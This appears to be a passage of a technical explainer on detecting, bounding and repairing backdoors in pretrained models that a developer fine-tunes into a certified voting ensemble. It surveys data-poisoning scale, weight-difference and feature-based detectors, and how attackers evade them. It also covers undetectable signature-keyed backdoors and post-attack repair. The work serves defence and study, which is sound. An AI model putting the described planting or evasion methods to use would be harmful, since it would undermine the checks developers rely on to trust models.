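An attacker who uploads an altered model can post a matching checksum next to it, so the developer needs to get the publisher's checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher signs the checksum with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, whatever website the file came from.

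Checksums and signatures therefore protect against altered re-uploads, but not against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a backdoored model. They also don't help if the pretraining data was poisoned. If a company had trained the 4-billion-parameter shell agent that Hu and colleagues studied without knowing the data was poisoned, it would have released the model with a valid signature.

The developer should also hash the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the configuration files and any code that comes with the model. An attacker can change a model's answers by altering any of these, without touching the weights.

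### Searching the pretraining corpus

A few publishers, including the Olmo team, release their pretraining corpora, so anyone can search them for poison. Olmo 3's web data contained 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor would be about one in 39 million of those.

False alarms are the first difficulty. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would produce 970,000 of them, which would take more than 8,000 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

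If the attacker plants many poisoned documents, the filter also has to remove nearly all of them. Cutting the poison to 100 documents would have stopped the gibberish backdoor, but other attacks may need more or fewer. The table shows the share of planted documents that a filter would have to remove to leave at most 100 or at most 10.

| Documents planted | Share to remove, leaving 100 | Share to remove, leaving 10 |
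|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

A search has to find only one planted document to reveal the poisoning. If it had a 2% chance of catching each of 250 documents, independently, it would miss all of them only 0.6% of the time. But an attacker will probably write his documents to a common pattern, so a search that misses one is likely to miss the rest. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary prose, which a filter for strange text would keep.

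Searching the training corpus works well when the developer knows what to look for, such as the address of a known malicious server. A search that finds nothing is evidence only that the corpus lacks the patterns she searched for. She also has to trust the publisher's claim that the weights were trained on this corpus and no other.

### Four methods for language models

Four studies test methods that don't require the pretraining data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal features that different backdoors share. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) has the defender plant a second backdoor and then remove it, which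 tends to remove the unknown one as well. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts and checks for malicious output.

None of the four studies tested a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data. Almost all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and Mahmoud and colleagues also planted one by editing weights directly.

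| Study | Models | Hidden behaviour | Main result | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, with Qwen2.5-0.5B reported separately | Agreeing with the user's wrong answer | Named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | The trusted base model and several clean fine-tuned copies |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, 4B to 32B | Six kinds, including harmful answers and refusals | Separated triggered from clean prompts with a score of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing | A clean version of a backdoored model, to find the features |
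| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Answering harmful requests | Cut attack success from 55–93% to 0–7% | Knowledge of the hidden behaviour |
| Hasan and Hossain | Six models, 3B to 15B | Naming a type of attack in reply to a malicious request | Found the backdoor in five of six models | A way to recognise malicious output |

### Reading a trigger from the weights

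Khilar's method first subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model, giving a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. For each token k in the vocabulary, let x[k] be the token's internal representation at a given layer of the base model. The length of ΔW x[k] measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. The raw score σ(k) is the average of these lengths over the relevant matrices.

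The raw scores are almost useless because every fine-tuned copy of a model tends to change its response to the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean copies:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The method then returns the alphabetic token with the highest z in any early layer. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

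Recovering 14 of 14 triggers is a strong result, but a method that missed 19% of backdoors would still have a 5% chance of doing that well. The method also failed against attackers who planned for it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and filled them with harmless changes, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. When the attacker penalised the score itself during training, the method recovered neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered test prompt. The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

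The subtraction is the greater problem for a partition ensemble, because the suspect and the reference both inherit any backdoor in the base model, so it largely cancels out of ΔW. Fifty voters fine-tuned from a poisoned base model on clean data could all pass the test. The test is still useful one stage earlier. A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model can compare it with the raw pretrained model it was tuned from, if she has both and can make some clean fine-tuned copies of the raw one. A clean result would support the claim that the publisher's fine-tuning added no backdoor, but it would be no evidence about pretraining.

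### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features out of many thousands. They gave a clean Qwen3-8B and several backdoored versions the same triggered prompts and recorded which features changed most. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one feature eliminated a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and lowered the success rate of another that made it give harmful advice by 81%. For the backdoor planted by weight editing, suppressing the most effective of the five lowered the success rate by 42%.

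One detection study trained a classifier on a single backdoor and tested it on all the others. The reported score is the probability that the classifier rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Because the classifier rates prompts, a developer can't use it to check that a base model is clean unless she already has a triggered prompt.

She could run the classifier on users' prompts after deployment, but triggers would be rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 prompts contain the trigger, and the classifier catches 70% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. It would catch 7 attacks and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

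Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features while training on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate for the harmful-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. These tests show that the method can stop a backdoor from forming during fine-tuning, but removing one that a voter has inherited is a different problem.

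### Planting a backdoor to remove another

The dummy-backdoor method removes existing backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues compared how different triggers change a model's internal activity. In the middle and later layers, two backdoors with the same purpose changed the activity in similar directions. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were of different types.

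The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests when a trigger she chose is present, then fine-tunes it again to refuse them despite that trigger. The second round of fine-tuning also weakens the attacker's backdoor, even though she never learns his trigger.

The attacker's triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a grammatical pattern. Attack success was the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse, judged by keywords. On Llama, it fell from 84%, 93% and 78% to 1%, 7% and 2% with the dummy backdoor, but only to 58%, 88% and 24% with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. General usefulness stayed about the same on Llama and Qwen, but on Mistral it fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

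A developer could treat her base model this way before copying it to the voters, using examples that don't depend on the dataset she splits. But she has to guess what the attacker wants. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. To remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor, she would probably need a dummy that makes an agent download and run a script. Their backdoor was also weak until fine-tuning, so the method might have little to act on in a raw pretrained model. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors for different purposes. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence.

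### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain's method requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the reply back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. This is meant to make the text drift towards the data on which the attacker fine-tuned the model. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", Mistral's eighth reply asked for database credentials, and the next one set off the backdoor.

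The experiment used 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. The chains set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 cases (19%), while repeating the same prompt ten times set one off in one case. No chain set off Gemma-3's backdoor. Two chains on the clean version of Llama-3.2 produced false alarms, both about surveillance, and the only detection on the backdoored Llama was also about surveillance. Stopping every chain after four steps removes the false alarms and still finds the backdoor in the same five models, although only 13 of the 23 successful chains had set it off by then. The four-step limit was chosen from the same data, so it would need to be tested on new data.

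This method is unlikely to work on pretraining poison. The attackers' fine-tuning data was 80% poisoned, so a model drifting towards its training data would soon reach the poison. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest model, a share about 500,000 times smaller.

### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test should reassure the developer depends on how likely the test was to catch the backdoor she fears. Suppose she thinks a base model has a 1% chance of carrying one. If a test catches 90% of such backdoors and never flags a clean model, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If the test catches none of them, the chance stays at 1%. The four studies provide no detection rate she can use for pretraining backdoors in language models. Hu and colleagues trained matching clean and poisoned models through every stage, and those models would be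 well suited to measuring that rate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests would help, but they have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a client who hires an untrusted provider to train a classifier. The provider keeps a secret key that lets him change the classifier's output on any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves two results, which differ in how much the client can see.

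If the client can only submit inputs and read outputs, the provider can hide a backdoor in any classifier by adding a check that looks for a valid digital signature within the input and changes the output if it finds one. A tester who found an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ would in effect have forged a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is secure.

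If the client can also read the weights, the proof covers much simpler models, namely two-layer networks whose random first-layer weights stay fixed during training. The provider draws these weights from a distribution that looks normal to anyone without the key. According to Khilar's summary, the result for networks with random Fourier features assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, and the result for random ReLU networks assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

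Goldwasser and colleagues also address persistence. Their construction places three copies of a network side by side and outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects only one copy and cannot change the majority, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network as it was. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of this training, but the network would not learn its new task either. Fifty voters fine-tuned from it would be identical, which would give the ensemble the largest possible certified radius, but the developer would notice that fine-tuning had done nothing. The construction therefore shows that further training does not always remove a backdoor, but not that an undetectable backdoor would survive fine-tuning that successfully teaches the network a new task.

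The 2022 result for readable weights does not cover ordinary language models, because they have many layers and training changes all of them. Later work comes closer to covering them. Khilar cites Choudhary and colleagues, who extend the result to pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, and Bogdanov and colleagues, whose backdoors in a class of deep networks would go undetected even by a tester with unlimited computing power.

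All of these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights himself, so they apply to dishonest publishers and altered re-uploads. An attacker who can only plant documents has to get the model to learn his trigger check from examples. Kaneko, whose argument Khilar also reports, concludes that a check too hard to learn can't be installed this way, and that anyone who can read the weights can reconstruct a learnable one. If Kaneko is right, a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data is detectable in principle, but the developer would still need a detection method that works on billions of weights.

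### Repairing a model after an attack

Sometimes the developer gets her evidence only after deployment, when someone notices a wrong answer. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) describes how a provider can then repair a pretrained encoder. A customer sends the provider two inputs of the same class, one that the customer's classifier gets wrong and one it gets right. The provider hides one portion of the misclassified input at a time and measures how much each contributes to the difference between the two inputs' representations. It takes the portions that contribute most as its estimate of the trigger.

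The provider then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_l \mathcal{L}_l + \lambda_g \mathcal{L}_g.$$

The first term brings the representations of the two inputs together, which corrects the reported error. The second keeps the representations of clean inputs close to what they were, so that other customers' classifiers still work. The third trains the encoder to represent clean inputs the same way with and without the estimated trigger, so that the repair extends to other triggered inputs. The two λ values balance the terms.

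Unlike the four language-model studies, *Mudjacking* includes tests with poisoned pretraining data. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class. For an image encoder with poisoned pretraining data, the repair lowered this rate from 94.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 62%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 2.6% to 57.6%. For an encoder with tampered weights, the repair lowered the attack success rate on STL10 from 99.8% to 2.4%.

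Repair can start only after someone catches the attack, and the provider needs a set of clean inputs. Liu and colleagues also assume that the customer who reports the error is honest, and leave malicious reports to future work. They found that repairing only the customer's classifier was not enough, because the encoder had already distorted the representations. Repairing 50 voters without repairing their base model would probably not be enough either. Once the developer has a repaired base model, she must fine-tune all 50 voters again and recompute every radius.

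### Distrusting both the encoder and the data

*Secure Transfer Learning* assumes that the encoder, the fine-tuning data, or both may be poisoned, possibly with the same trigger. The user has the resources to train only the last few layers and has no separate supply of clean data.

Existing defences did badly under these conditions. In one test with a clean encoder, 20% of the examples in the attacker's chosen class were poisoned. Without a defence, a trigger patch worked on 92% of test images. The best of six methods for finding poisoned examples lowered that to 59%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85% to 78%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues explain that when only the last layers are trained, the poisoned examples don't stand out from the clean ones.

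The paper's own method, T-Core, looks for clean data instead of poison, on the grounds that a small trustworthy set is easier to identify. It first trains a model on all the data and selects a few examples per class whose relationship to their neighbours stays the same from layer to layer. It enlarges this set by training the model to forget the selected examples while learning the rest, then adding the examples the model predicts worst. It uses the enlarged set to identify which channels of the encoder to trust, and trains the final model from the trusted data and channels, gradually adding more. The evaluation covers five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, using five image collections, and the paper reports that T-Core was more effective than all 14 existing defences tested.

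T-Core offers no proof, and combining it with a partition ensemble requires care. The certificate assumes that each voter depends only on the base model and its own part of the data. That assumption would fail if a developer ran T-Core once on her whole dataset and passed the trusted channels to all 50 voters, as it can when she tunes settings on that dataset. It would hold if she ran T-Core separately within each part, but the method would then have to find its trustworthy examples in a fiftieth of the data, and nobody has tested whether it can.

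### Wording for a conditional certificate

A developer who publishes a certified radius should separate what she has proved from what she assumes. She can also assume only that the base model has no backdoor that affects the ensemble's choices on her task, since other backdoors do no harm there. The following wording is for an ensemble that picks one of 150 software tools and votes 44 to 6 on a question. M is the base model's name and H is its checksum.

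> This certificate covers one answer, which 44 of our 50 voters chose. We fine-tuned every voter from base model M, version 1.0, whose files have the SHA-256 checksum H. We chose M and all the training settings before we looked at the fine-tuning data. We have proved that, with these weights, inserting or deleting up to 18 fine-tuning examples in total cannot change the answer, even if M has a backdoor. Replacing an example counts as two changes. We assume that M has no backdoor that affects which of the 150 tools the voters choose. If this is false, a trigger in the question could change every vote, and the figure of 18 gives no protection against it. We have three pieces of evidence for the assumption. First, the checksum matches the one that M's publisher signed, which rules out changes to the files after release but is no evidence about the publisher's conduct or training data. Second,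 we searched the pretraining corpus that the publisher released for passages that tell the reader to prefer one of the 150 tools, and reviewed every match. We would have missed poisoned documents that use other wording. Third, we compared M with the raw pretrained model from which the publisher made it, using a test that found 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in models with less than half a billion parameters. It flagged nothing, but it cannot find a backdoor that the raw model already had, and an attacker who knows the test can evade it. We have not tested for backdoors acquired in pretraining because we know of no test for them with a measured detection rate. We will withdraw this certificate if anyone reports a trigger that works on M, and issue a new one if we change M, the training code or the settings.
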